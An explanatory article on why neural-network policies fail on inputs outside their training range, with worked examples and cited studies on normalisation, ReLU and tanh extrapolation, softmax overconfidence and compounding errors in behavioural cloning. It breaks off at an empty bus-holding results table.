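# Why learned policies fail on inputs outside their training range, and how normalisation helps

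## Policies, input scale and the range seen in training

A policy is a function that maps what an agent observes to an action. The agent may be a robot, a traffic light or a program that manages a data centre. The function is often a neural network, and a training algorithm fits its parameters to data. Each number that enters the network, such as a speed, a price or a queue length, is called a feature. The fit is reliable for feature values like those in the data. When the policy runs on very different values, because demand has grown or a sensor has changed units, its actions can become extreme, constant or useless. Normalisation, which rescales features into a stable range, is a standard protection, but it works against only some of these changes.

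Consider a controller that reads the load on a web service, in requests per second, and outputs a percentage by which to raise or lower the service's capacity. During training, the load had a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. Months later, it has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 20.

### Two ways to train a policy

A neural network computes its output in layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant and passes the sum through a fixed curve called the activation function. Two common curves are the hyperbolic tangent, which flattens out at −1 and 1, and the ReLU, which returns zero for negative sums and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training uses feedback to choose the weights and constants. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, distinguishes two kinds of feedback, rewards and demonstrations.

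In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, often in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward after each step. For the load controller, the reward might fall with every slow response and every idle server. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the goal as a policy that maximises the sum of expected rewards. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (Taschin, Lazraq and colleagues, 2025) studies a typical case, a traffic-signal controller that takes queue lengths at a junction as its features and chooses which movements get a green light.

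Imitation learning starts from an expert, often a human operator, who does the task while a program records pairs of observation and action. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, treats those pairs as a regression problem. With M recorded pairs (s, a) and a network f with parameters θ, the algorithm minimises

(1/M) · Σ (a − f(s, θ))²

by gradient descent: it computes how the error changes with each parameter and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the error.

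Either way, the algorithm scores the network only on situations that occurred during training. If no record contains a load of 200, no term in the sum above depends on the output at 200. Two networks that give the same output for every recorded load can differ by any amount at 200 and still have the same training error.

### Standardisation and the load example

Features arrive in whatever units the sensors use, so engineers usually standardise them first:

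z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the raw reading, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that feature over the training data. The result, a z-score, is the number of standard deviations the reading lies above or below the mean.

One reason to normalise inputs is that it helps networks learn. Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, trace this idea to early work by Yann LeCun and others, who found that networks train better when their features are centred on zero and have similar distributions. A single linear unit shows why, because the slope of its squared error with respect to each weight is proportional to the value of that weight's feature. Raw inputs of 100 for load and 0.02 for failure rate therefore produce slopes that differ by a factor of 5,000. A training step small enough to keep the load's weight stable barely changes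 the other weight.

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *NASDAQ*, found a related imbalance in OFENet, a reinforcement-learning method that also trains a network to predict the agent's next observation. On the hardest tasks, a few observation dimensions with large ranges accounted for most of the prediction error and therefore most of the gradient, which tends to make the network neglect the rest. The prediction error was 0.015 on a simulated four-legged walker and 272 on a simulated running dog, where OFENet scored 66 against a competitor's 300. The raw values caused the problem as prediction targets rather than as inputs, but Liu and colleagues propose the same remedy of normalising each dimension.

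All of that concerns training. A policy can also fail in use, and this can happen to a network whose training inputs were perfectly scaled. In training, the load controller's readings of 90, 100 and 120 become z-scores of −1, 0 and 2. If the load followed a normal distribution, 99.7 per cent of the scores lay between −3 and 3. Once the service has grown, an ordinary reading of 200 becomes

(200 − 100) / 10 = 10

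The scores in the new regime (a period in which the statistics stay roughly constant) have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. Most fall between 6 and 14, and fewer than one in a thousand falls below 3.

Standardisation with fixed training statistics therefore gives no protection here, because it changes the units of a reading but not its distance from the training data in standard deviations. Berthelier and colleagues make the same point about forecasting models, where μ and σ no longer describe the incoming data after a shift. Standardised with the new regime's own mean and standard deviation, the reading would become (200 − 200) / 20 = 0. This is why running statistics, which a program updates as observations arrive, are attractive.

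### Where the training range ends

A network extrapolates when it produces an output for an input outside its training range. Researchers define the boundary of that range in two ways.

Some papers define the training range as the support of the training distribution. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) formally defines the support as the set of points for which every neighbourhood, however small, has positive probability. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) define extrapolation as prediction on a domain larger than this support, and measure it by the average loss over inputs outside it. They found that the outputs of ReLU networks continue in nearly straight lines outside the support.

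Others use the convex hull of the training points, which is the smallest region that contains all of them and the straight line between any two points in the region. For one feature, this is the interval from the lowest recorded value to the highest. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product*, remark that the two definitions are not completely compatible. If a service runs at loads near 100 by night and near 200 by day, and never in between, a load of 150 is inside the hull but outside the support. If the highest of a thousand training readings is 131, a new reading of 133 from the same distribution is outside the hull but inside the support.

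With many features, falling outside the hull of the training data is almost useless as a warning that a model will fail. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. For large d, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull of N earlier ones unless N exceeds about 2^(d/2) / d, which for 100 features is roughly eleven trillion training points. They found a similar pattern in ImageNet photographs encoded by a pretrained network. With 10 of the 512 coordinates picked at random, about 90 per cent of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images, but only 26 per cent did with 20 coordinates and 1 per cent with 30. Image classifiers still work well on such data. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) contains the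 same observation that data with many intrinsic dimensions require extrapolation in the hull sense even when the distribution has not shifted, because most of the volume lies near the boundary.

"Extrapolation" here means prediction outside the region that the training data populate. This definition is more useful than "outside the support" because a normal distribution has positive density everywhere. If load is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, a load of 200 is formally within the support, even though it would be reached less than once in 10²³ readings. The region must also account for combinations of features, since a load of 115 and an empty queue may each be common and yet never have occurred together.

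### What changed, when it changed, and the visible effect

Inputs leave the training range for many reasons. The literature often treats distribution shift, out-of-distribution generalisation and non-stationarity as separate problems. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) treat them as partial descriptions of the same events. They ask what changed in each event, when it changed and what an observer can measure afterwards.

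They start from a single step of interaction. The environment is in a state s, the agent receives an observation o and takes an action a, and the environment moves to a state s′ and yields a reward r. The probability of the whole step is a product of five factors:

p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

A distribution shift is a difference in this joint probability between two situations. It requires a change in at least one of the mechanisms that generate the factors. The first factor is a separate mechanism only at the start of an episode, because the previous step produces each later state. For the load controller, the five kinds of change might look like this.

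| Component | What it governs | A possible change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial-state distribution | The state when an episode starts | Operators restart the controller at noon, no longer at midnight |
| Observation mechanism | How a state becomes a reading | The meter counts requests per two seconds, so every reading doubles |
| Policy implementation | How the network's computation becomes an action | The network moves to a chip with lower numerical precision |
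| Transition dynamics | How the next state follows from state and action | The number of users doubles |
| Reward mechanism | The reward for a step | Servers become more expensive |

The other two terms describe when the change happens, not which component changed. If the change falls between training and use, the policy faces a test of out-of-distribution generalisation. For example, engineers might train the controller on last year's logs and install it after the traffic has doubled. If the traffic doubles while the controller is running, the environment is non-stationary. Both terms apply if traffic grows during training and keeps growing after installation.

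Wibowo and colleagues define a shift as a change in how the environment works, so varying data alone do not count. In their example, obstacles move one cell per step under a fixed rule. The observations differ at every step, but a shift occurs only if someone replaces the rule. Behavioural cloning is harder to classify, because a cloned policy's small errors can carry it into states that the expert never visited. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists covariate shift, a mismatch between training inputs and inputs in use, among the primary obstacles to trusting such policies. Under Wibowo and colleagues' definition there is no shift, because the environment works as before, even though the inputs are out of range.

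The visible effects of a shift, such as different trajectories or lower returns, can be a poor guide to its cause. If a measured load has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, its mean rises to about 200 whether the meter starts reading double or the number of users doubles. A shift can even leave the distribution of observations unchanged. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent begins 70 per cent of its episodes on the left, and its camera reports the side correctly. Then the share of left starts drops to 30 per cent, and at the same time the camera begins to swap left and right. The agent observes "left" with probability 0.7 in both situations and can detect the difference only by moving.

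Policies respond very differently to shifts from different sources. Wibowo and colleagues tabulate results from the benchmark Robust-Gymnasium for PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, on a simulated running robot. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 on the observations cut the return from 5,751 to 901. Noise of the same size on the actions cut it to 3,790, though the comparison is rough because equal deviations need not be equally severe disturbances. In their own grid-world experiment, static obstacles began to move partway through training. DQN, another standard algorithm, returned close to its earlier success rate, but PPO recovered little. A claim that a method is "robust to distribution shift" therefore means very little unless the reader knows which component the experimenters changed.

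### Changed inputs and changed relations

Whether rescaling inputs can repair a policy depends first on the kind of shift. Taschin and colleagues call it covariate shift, or more plainly input shift, when the distribution of inputs changes but the right output for any given input stays the same. At a junction, for example, the volume of traffic in each lane drifts away from the volumes in training. In a concept shift, or changed relation, the right output for a given input changes. The same queue lengths now precede a different pattern of arrivals, so they call for a different signal. Rescaling alters only the numbers that enter the network, so it may repair an input shift but can't repair a changed relation.

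Whether the relation between input and correct action has changed depends on how the input is written. When the meter starts reporting double, the relation changes in raw readings, since the right action at 200 is now the one that used to be right at 100. It stays the same in z-scores computed with the new statistics, because (2x − 200) / 20 equals (x − 100) / 10 for every old reading x, so rescaling restores the controller completely. Rescaling also works if the number of users has really doubled and the operators have doubled the fleet of servers to match, so that an ordinary load again requires no change in capacity.

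Now suppose that the number of users has doubled but the fleet size has not. A load of 200 is an overload, and the right action is to add capacity at once. Rescaling with the new statistics turns this reading into 0 and hides the overload, so the controller leaves capacity unchanged, as it learned to do at an ordinary load. Rescaling works only if the relation between the rescaled feature and the right action stays constant. Berthelier and colleagues report a similar limit in forecasting, where rescaling each stretch of data by its own statistics eases many input shifts but does not resolve changes in the relation between inputs and outputs, and discards level and scale that may carry predictive information.

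Training data alone cannot show which case applies. Chen and Xia prove that the usual measure of a changed relation is ill-defined when new inputs fall outside the training support. That measure compares the old and new relations at the new inputs, but the old relation has no determinate value at points that had zero probability. The measure can therefore be any number, and no amount of old data helps to estimate it. Their replacement matches new inputs to nearby training inputs and compares their outputs, so it needs labelled examples from the new conditions. For the load controller, somebody has to find out how much capacity the service needs at a load of 200.

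## What a network computes outside its training range

The training data do not determine the load controller's action at a load of 200, so the action depends on the network's form and the weights that training happened to produce. For ReLU networks, the result is simple enough to work out by hand.

### Straight pieces, and a last piece without end

Suppose the load controller has only two hidden units. It reads the standardised load z and computes

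u(z) = 0.8 · relu(z + 1) − 0.5 · relu(z − 1)

Its action is tanh(u), which always lies between −1 and 1, and a fixed formula turns the action into a change in capacity. (The weights are arbitrary. A trained controller would return an action near zero at an ordinary load.)

Each unit is either off and adds nothing, or on and adds a straight line. One switches on at z = −1 and the other at z = 1, which gives three pieces:

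- below −1, u = 0
- between −1 and 1, u = 0.8z + 0.8
- above 1, u = 0.3z + 1.3

No unit switches above z = 1, so the third formula holds for every larger z, whether 2 or 10 million. Only about one in six training readings lies above 1, and nearly all of those lie below 3, so training tests the third formula almost entirely on readings between 1 and 3.

| Load | z | u | Action | Change in action per unit of z |
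| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| 120 | 2 | 1.9 | 0.96 | 0.026 |
| 200 | 10 | 4.3 | 0.9996 | 0.0002 |

As the load rises, u keeps growing, but its tanh levels off. Between loads of 90 and 110, the action climbs from 0 to 0.92. Between 160 and 240, where about 95 per cent of the new readings fall, it rises only from 0.996 to just under 1, so the controller gives practically the same action at every load it now receives.

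The same reasoning works for any number of ReLU units, layers and features, as Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) explain in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Once we fix which units are on, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a constant, and these steps combine into one of the same form, f(x) = Vx + a. This formula holds throughout the region of inputs where the same units stay on. The region is convex because each unit's switching condition cuts the input space along a flat boundary. A finite network has finitely many such regions.

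Scaling an input up moves it outwards along a ray from the origin. The ray can't leave a region and come back, because a convex region would contain the stretch in between. It must therefore eventually enter a region that it never leaves, and from there on the output follows a straight line.

### How soon the output becomes straight

That argument doesn't establish how far outside the training data a network stops bending. A wide network could have many kinks far beyond the data, but Xu and colleagues show that this rarely happens after ordinary training.

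Their Theorem 1 concerns a two-layer ReLU network trained with squared error in the "neural tangent kernel" regime. In this idealisation, the network is infinitely wide, its weights start at suitably scaled random values, and gradient descent takes infinitesimally small steps. Training is then equivalent to kernel regression, an older statistical method whose solution has an explicit formula. Take any direction v from the origin, and a point tv at distance t along it. As t grows,

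(f(tv + hv) − f(tv)) / h → β_v for every h > 0

where β_v is a constant that depends on the training data and the direction. The slope comes within ε of β_v once t is of order 1/ε, so doubling the distance roughly halves the bound on the remaining error.

Intuitively, the rate depends on how many units still switch beyond distance t. A unit with weights w and constant b switches where t(w · v) + b = 0, so it can switch beyond distance t only if |w · v| is less than |b|/t. The weights start out random and training in this regime barely changes them, so the share of units that meet this condition shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

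Wu and colleagues extend the result to fully connected ReLU networks of any depth. They also prove that networks which multiply activations together can extrapolate as higher-degree polynomials, so whether a trained network extrapolates in a straight line depends on its architecture.

Real networks are finite, so Xu and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ReLU networks with two or four layers on simple nonlinear functions, in more than 2,000 combinations of data and settings. For each trained network, they followed 5,000 random rays from the edge of the training region out to ten times its range. They recorded about 100 predictions along each ray and fitted a straight line to them. The fit's R², which is 1 for a perfect line, was above 0.99 in more than 96 per cent of cases. (The paper's main text has "always", which overstates the count in its appendix.) This is strong evidence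 that predictions are nearly linear far from the training data, but weaker evidence about the area just outside it, because a bend within the first few per cent of such a long stretch would hardly lower R².

Theorem 1 is about distance from the origin, which can differ from distance from the training data. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, covers the reverse case, where the training data lie very far from the origin and the new input lies close to it. In that case, an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network extrapolates as a quadratic. Its output can curve because the network has infinitely many kinks, which random initialisation concentrates around the origin. A controller trained on raw loads near 100 would face a mild version of this case if an outage sent the load towards zero. Standardisation centres the training data on the origin,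 so a reading that drifts out of range moves away from the origin, as in Theorem 1.

### When a straight continuation is correct

Linear extrapolation is wrong for most functions. Xu and colleagues trained networks on inputs between −1 and 1, or a narrower range, and tested them on ranges extending up to 10. The networks failed to extrapolate quadratic functions, sums of cosines and sums of square roots. With suitable settings, they did extrapolate the sum of the inputs' absolute values, which has kinks but is linear along every ray from the origin.

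Even when the target is linear, whether the network extrapolates correctly depends on the training data. Theorem 2 covers the target g(x) = β · x and the same idealised two-layer network. It requires the support of the training distribution to contain a connected set that meets every ray from the origin, as a cube centred on the origin does. The trained network then converges in probability to β · x at every input, however distant, as the number of examples grows. With d features, 2d examples are enough if they consist of d mutually perpendicular vectors and their negatives. Xu and colleagues computed the infinite-width solution for 100 such training sets, and the test error was zero to machine precision.

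They then removed some directions from the training data. In experiments with up to 32 features, they held the first feature at 0.1 throughout training, or restricted some features to only positive or only negative values. The target was still linear, but the errors outside the training range were much larger.

If a feature never varies during training, its weight has the same effect on a unit as the unit's constant term, so the data cannot separate the two. The weight ends up at a more or less arbitrary value, which does no harm until the feature changes. Dividing the feature by a near-zero training spread magnifies any such change. If an engineer trains the load controller during a month when the failure rate stays at 0.02, there is no reason to expect a sensible response when the rate reaches 0.05.

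If the training data lacks some combinations of features, such as a high load with an empty queue, it also lacks some directions, so Theorem 2 no longer applies even if each feature varied widely. Xu and colleagues give the example of photographs in which camels appear only in deserts.

*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader condition for ReLU networks. The target must consist of straight pieces, and all of its kinks must lie inside the training range. For example, a network trained on an interval around zero recovers the absolute value of x with almost no error at any distance, but one trained on three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth does not reproduce the other 47, although it could represent all of them.

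Control rules often change slope at inputs outside the training range. Suppose the right increase in capacity is proportional to load until the data centre runs out of servers, at a load of 170. Every training reading was well below 170, so nothing in the data would make the network's output change slope there.

### Other activation functions

Networks with different activation functions fail in different ways, as Kumar (2025) shows in *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering*. Kumar trained three networks, which differed only in their activation function, to predict how far the ground settles under a new building. The settlement after t years was 100 · (1 − e^(−t/2)) millimetres, and the training data were 20 observations from the first two years. All three networks matched the training data to within 2 or 3 mm.

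By year ten the true settlement is 99.3 mm. The ReLU network predicted about 290 mm. Its last linear piece was steeper than the true curve at the end of the training range, whose slope would have led to about 210 mm. The networks with tanh and sigmoid units (a sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that flattens at 0 and 1) predicted 60 to 61 mm, as if the ground had almost stopped moving after year two.

Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, prove that flattening is general for tanh and sigmoid networks with one input. If b is the upper end of the training interval, there are constants c, C and κ such that

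|f(x) − c| ≤ C · e^(−κ(x − b))

as x grows, and a similar bound holds below the interval. The output therefore approaches a constant exponentially fast. But κ depends on the trained weights, and a unit with a small weight flattens late, so the theorem does not determine how far outside the data the plateau begins. It doesn't determine the plateau's height either. Rocha and colleagues trained a sigmoid network on x² between −3 and 3, where the target reaches 9 at the edges. The output went on rising outside the interval and levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

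GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is standard in transformers, is nearly linear for large positive inputs and nearly zero for large negative ones. A GELU network's output can still grow in both directions, because units with positive input weights become linear on the right and units with negative input weights become linear on the left. When Rocha and colleagues trained a GELU network with 64 units on the same x² task, 34 units had positive input weights and 30 had negative ones. The resulting slopes were 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left, so at x = 200 the network returned about 1,100, where the target is 40,000. Of 15 networks of various widths, 14 grew in both directions. The exception, which fit poorly, had only positive input weights and went flat on the left.

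Extrapolation improves when the activation function resembles the target. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, tanh networks extrapolated a tanh target well if the training range was wide enough, but did badly on other targets. Two-layer networks with a squaring activation extrapolated quadratics, while four-layer ones did not, because stacking squares produces polynomials of higher degree. Choosing an activation this way requires already knowing the shape of the right policy outside the data.

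### Rising confidence far from the data

Some policies, like the traffic-signal controller, choose among a few discrete actions. A network for this purpose usually computes one score f_k per option, and a function called the softmax converts the scores to probabilities:

p_k = e^(f_k) / Σ e^(f_r)

Hein and colleagues prove that, for almost every input x to a ReLU network, the largest of these probabilities tends to 1 as x is scaled up without limit. The probabilities therefore don't even out in a way that could warn that the input is strange. The only condition is that no two options have exactly the same linear coefficients within a region, and ordinary training is very unlikely to break it.

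The proof uses the last straight piece, far enough along the ray that every score is a linear function of the scaling factor. The score with the largest slope eventually exceeds the others, by a margin that grows in proportion to the distance. The softmax depends on the exponentials of these margins, so the other probabilities shrink towards zero.

Hein and colleagues measured how far they had to scale up images of random noise before a classifier assigned 99.9 per cent probability to some class. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and 28.1 for one of house numbers. For classifiers of small photographs, it was 8.1 with training on CIFAR-10 and 9.9 with training on CIFAR-100.

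Training with a penalty on confident predictions for noise images, and for the worst variants near each one, raised the median factor for CIFAR-10 from 8.1 to 45.3, but for CIFAR-100 it stayed at 9.9. Better training can postpone the effect but does not remove it. Neither does dividing all the scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, because the top score's lead over the others still grows without limit.

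High confidence far from the training data is partly a property of ReLU networks rather than of classifiers in general. Hein and colleagues show that in a radial basis function network, whose units respond only near particular training points, the class probabilities approach equality far from the data. The theorem for ReLU networks also requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded, but loads and queue lengths have no comparable ceiling. A junction controller may pick a green phase with 99.9 per cent probability both in ordinary traffic and when a queue is ten times longer than any in its training data.

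### Drift towards a constant

In experiments on image and text models, however, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that predictions often moved towards one fixed value as inputs became less like the training data (*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*). This value was close to the "optimal constant solution", the single output that minimises the average training loss when the network has to ignore its input. For squared error, this is the mean of the training targets, and for a classifier it is the frequency of each class.

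Predictions drifted towards a constant on eight datasets, with three loss functions, in both convolutional networks and transformers. The shifts included blurred faces, sketches in place of photographs, and product reviews by new users. A separate small model, trained to tell the new data from the training data, measured the size of each shift. The more easily it could tell them apart, the closer the predictions tended to be to the constant.

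Kang and colleagues trace the drift to the inner layers. After training, the weight matrices respond strongly to only a few directions, and the activations of familiar inputs line up with those directions. Unfamiliar inputs line up less well, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer until the constants added at each layer dominate the output. The output the researchers computed from those constants alone closely matched the optimal constant solution.

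Some inputs move predictions away from the constant instead. Inputs designed to fool a digit classifier did this, and they produced larger internal activations. When a network estimated age from faces, blurring the images moved its predictions towards the constant, but adding speckled "impulse" noise moved them away, towards higher ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

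Rocha and colleagues attribute the difference between outputs that grow without limit and outputs that converge to a constant mainly to architecture. They expect divergence from networks with few inputs, an unbounded output and no normalisation layers. They expect convergence where inputs have many dimensions, or where a softmax or normalisation limits the output. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne prove in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) that a single layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations for each input separately, bounds the expected output of an infinitely wide trained network. But Kang and colleagues found similar shrinkage in networks without normalisation layers. A softmax also keeps probabilities between 0 and 1 without stopping one of them from approaching 1.

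The kind of shift seems at least as important. Xu and Hein and their colleagues study increasingly large inputs. Kang and colleagues mostly change the pattern in an image while keeping its pixel values within a fixed range, and their theorems assume inputs of length at most 1. This assumption is essential because their main theorem covers ReLU networks without added constants. Doubling the input to such a network doubles its output, since relu(2x) = 2 · relu(x), so the output cannot settle on a non-zero constant as the input grows.

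A policy that reads a few numbers, one of which keeps rising, should therefore behave like the two-unit example. If a robot steers by camera and meets fog for the first time, its policy's output is more likely to drift towards a constant. Policies with hundreds of numerical features lie in between, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet predict when the drift will occur.

There is limited evidence from tabular data, which resembles many policies' inputs more closely than photographs do. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) study pretrained networks that classify new rows of a table after reading labelled ones. They argue that these models become less certain on shifted rows, and use this to detect harmful shifts. Their proof covers only extreme shifts, and its main condition failed on all ten benchmarks where they estimated it.

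Where the drift occurs, its effect depends on which action the constant output leads to. Kang and colleagues gave an image classifier the option to abstain, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. One network learned to predict the reward of each option. A blind guess among ten classes earns −3.5 on average, so the constant output it drifted towards favoured abstaining, and it abstained more often as the images became less like the training data. An ordinary classifier drifted towards the class frequencies and kept guessing, because abstaining is not one of the classes.

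Kang and colleagues leave imitation learning to future work, but for a policy cloned with squared error, the constant is the average recorded action. If operators raised and lowered capacity about equally often, that average is close to no change, which would be the wrong response to an overload. The mistake might also go unnoticed for some time because, as Rocha and colleagues point out, a plausible constant looks less suspicious than an output that visibly diverges.

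## How an out-of-range input makes a policy fail

A policy's action changes the system it controls, so a bad action on an out-of-range input also affects later inputs, whereas a forecasting model's bad forecast does not. If the action doesn't bring the system back towards the training range, the next input will also be out of range, and may be further out. What happens next depends on what the policy outputs outside that range and how fast the system moves away from it without correction.

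### A worked example

Take a system whose state is a single number x, such as the amount by which a queue exceeds its target length. At each step, the state becomes

x′ = 1.1x + a

where a is the policy's action. With no action, x grows by 10 per cent per step, as a queue might if impatient users kept resending their requests. The right rule is a = −0.6x. It gives x′ = 0.5x, which halves the deviation at every step.

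Suppose the training data covered only values of x between −2 and 2, and a network reproduces the rule perfectly there. Above 2 its output stays at −1.2, and below −2 it stays at 1.2. This is called saturation, where the output stays at its limit and barely responds to the input. The two-unit load controller also saturated at loads around 200, where its action stayed close to 1.

At x = 10 the right action is −6, but the network still returns −1.2. The state goes to 11 − 1.2 = 9.8 and then to 9.58, so the system recovers slowly. At x = 14 the network also returns −1.2, and the state goes to 15.4 − 1.2 = 14.2 and then to 14.42. The action has the right sign but is too weak, so every step takes the system further from the training data.

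| Step | Right rule, from 10 | Network, from 10 | Network, from 14 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| 1 | 5 | 9.8 | 14.2 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 9.58 | 14.42 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 6.8 | 17.2 |
| 20 | 0.00001 | 0.24 | 25.5 |

The threshold is x = 12, where the system's own growth of 1.2 per step exactly cancels the action. Outside the training range, the distance from 12 grows by 10 per cent per step on either side:

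x_t − 12 = 1.1^t · (x_0 − 12)

Starting from 10, the network takes 17 steps to return to the training range, while the right rule takes three. Starting from 11.9, the network takes 49. After 20 steps, the state is at 11.3 if it started at 11.9, and at 12.7 if it started at 12.1, so someone who stopped the test then could easily miss that only the first run will recover.

A ReLU network with an unbounded output would continue along a straight line instead of going flat. Suppose that above 2 its action is −1.2 − k(x − 2), with the mirror image below −2. The correct slope k is 0.6, but any k between 0.1 and 2.1 brings the system back from any start. With k = 0.05 there is again a threshold, now at 22, beyond which the state grows without limit. With k = 2.5 each correction overshoots, and from starts beyond 9.5 the state oscillates with growing amplitude. The system can therefore recover even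 when the slope is badly wrong, as long as the action keeps responding to the state.

The equipment can also limit the action. If the servers or motors cannot deliver an action larger than 1.2, no policy can recover from a state above 12. An engineer who sees a saturated action should check whether the equipment could have delivered a larger one before concluding that the network is at fault.

A slow drift can cause a sudden failure in the same system. With a constant push d added at every step, the system becomes x′ = 1.1x + a + d, and the right rule settles at x = 2d. For d up to 1, this is inside the training range, so the network settles at the same place and its performance looks perfect. But its threshold for recovery falls from 12 to 12 − 10d. At d = 0.9, the network holds the state at 1.8 but cannot recover from a shock that takes the state above 3. At d = 1.1, the right rule would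 settle at 2.2, only just out of range, but the network, started at zero, passes 2 on the fourth step and never returns.

### Errors that accumulate over an episode

The policy in this example was perfect inside its training range. A real policy makes small errors everywhere, and these can carry it out of range without any outside shock. *Behavioral Cloning Breaks in Predictable Ways (and What Helps)* (2026) restates a well-known bound on the damage for cloned policies:

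J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

J is the expected total cost of an episode, π* is the expert, π̂ is the clone, T is the number of steps, and ε is the clone's average error per step in situations like those the expert encounters. The bound comes from the paper that introduced DAgger, a method in which the expert also labels the states the learner reaches on its own.

The bound grows with the square of T, the number of steps in an episode, because a mistake can add penalties on later steps as well as its own. Suppose the penalty at each step is at most 1, and a single mistake can leave the policy in unfamiliar states until the episode ends. The policy has T chances to make that mistake, which can add up to T to the total penalty. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, mistakes that affected only their own step would add 0.1 to the total, while the bound allows up to 10.

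This is a worst case. In the worked example, an error e in one action shifts the next state by e. The correct rule then halves the shift at every step, so the shifts add up to only 2e. Errors compound when they push the system outside the region where the policy corrects them.

In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) studied such failures on a simulated robot arm, using scripted demonstrations that imitate the narrow, smooth movements of human operators. On two tasks, policies that chose a new action at every step almost completely failed, while policies that committed to 25 actions at a time, or half a second of movement, did well. On the longer task, committing to 25 actions reduced the maximum number of decisions from 1,250 to 50. The simulator supplied fresh demonstrations throughout training, so the failures were not due to a lack of data.

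Compounding is probably only part of the explanation. A policy that acted at every step on an observation up to nine steps old also performed strongly, though not as well as the one that committed to 25 actions. Park and Levine suggest that the demonstrations follow plans that cannot be inferred from the current state, so a policy that chooses afresh at every step cannot reproduce them. When they removed this dependence by making the script draw a new plan at every step, the gap shrank but did not close.

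Policies that also received the previous 24 states fitted the demonstrations better but performed worse. One explanation is that the policy learns to repeat its last action. Another is that more inputs create more ways to fall outside the training range.

### Equal training loss, unequal success

The scale of a policy's inputs can affect how it behaves in the states that its own errors lead to. Park and Levine tested this on two tasks. In one, the arm places two blocks at set positions, and in the other it moves a tightly fitting disk from one peg to another. The policy reads the state of the arm and the objects as 37 or 39 numbers. The experiment compared four ways of scaling them:

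- a scale that the researchers chose by hand for each number
- standardisation of every number to the same range
- standardisation, with the spatial coordinates then multiplied by 0.1
- standardisation, with the spatial coordinates then multiplied by 10

All four carry the same information, because multiplying by 10 is reversible. In principle, the network's first layer could reverse it by dividing the corresponding weights by 10.

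The four policies had nearly identical training and validation losses, but their task success differed substantially. Park and Levine report success as learning curves averaged over two random seeds, so the evidence that scale matters is stronger than any estimate of how much it matters. Overfitting cannot be the cause, because training replaced old demonstrations with 25,000 new ones every 100,000 steps. The networks used layer normalisation internally, but this evidently did not remove the effect of scale.

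Park and Levine think the policies generalise differently to states outside the demonstrations. To check, they ran each policy on the disk task and generated a new expert plan from every state it reached. The gap between the policy's action and the expert's in those states correlated with success more closely than the error on held-out demonstrations did. The measure is imperfect because two quite different plans can both be good.

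A likely reason is that scale affects which features a network relies on. When the coordinates are ten times larger, a one-centimetre displacement changes the input ten times as much, so training can fit actions that depend on position with smaller weights. Park and Levine suggest that a policy that relies on the object should cope better with new situations than one that relies on the arm's joint angles. Both can fit the demonstrations equally well, because the object's position and the joint angles vary together in the demonstrations.

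This experiment shows that an engineer cannot choose between scalings by comparing losses, and has to run the policies on the task. It doesn't measure the harm from a change of scale after training, because nothing drifted and each policy used the same scaling in training and in use.

### Bus holding at up to 50 times normal demand

*Arithmetic Actor Heads and Training Stabilization for Out-of-Distribution Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zheng and Zhang, 2026) measures how far performance falls when demand moves outside the training range. Its simulator runs buses on 12 urban lines. A late bus finds more passengers waiting, loses more time while they board and falls further behind, until the next bus catches up with it. A policy can counter this by holding buses at stops. When a bus arrives, the policy reads 15 features, including the gaps between buses, the passenger load, the boarding rate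 and the delay. It returns an action a between −1 and 1, and the bus waits for 30(a + 1) seconds. A saturated policy would therefore either hold every bus for a minute (a = 1) or never hold any (a = −1).

Zhang and colleagues trained six kinds of policy at normal demand, with 10 random seeds for each and 500 episodes per seed. From each run they kept the version that scored best at normal demand. They then multiplied the passenger arrival rate by up to 50 for a whole five-hour episode. The table gives the median return over the 10 seeds, in thousands. Returns are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

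| Policy | 1× | 2× | 5× | 10× | 20× | 50× |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
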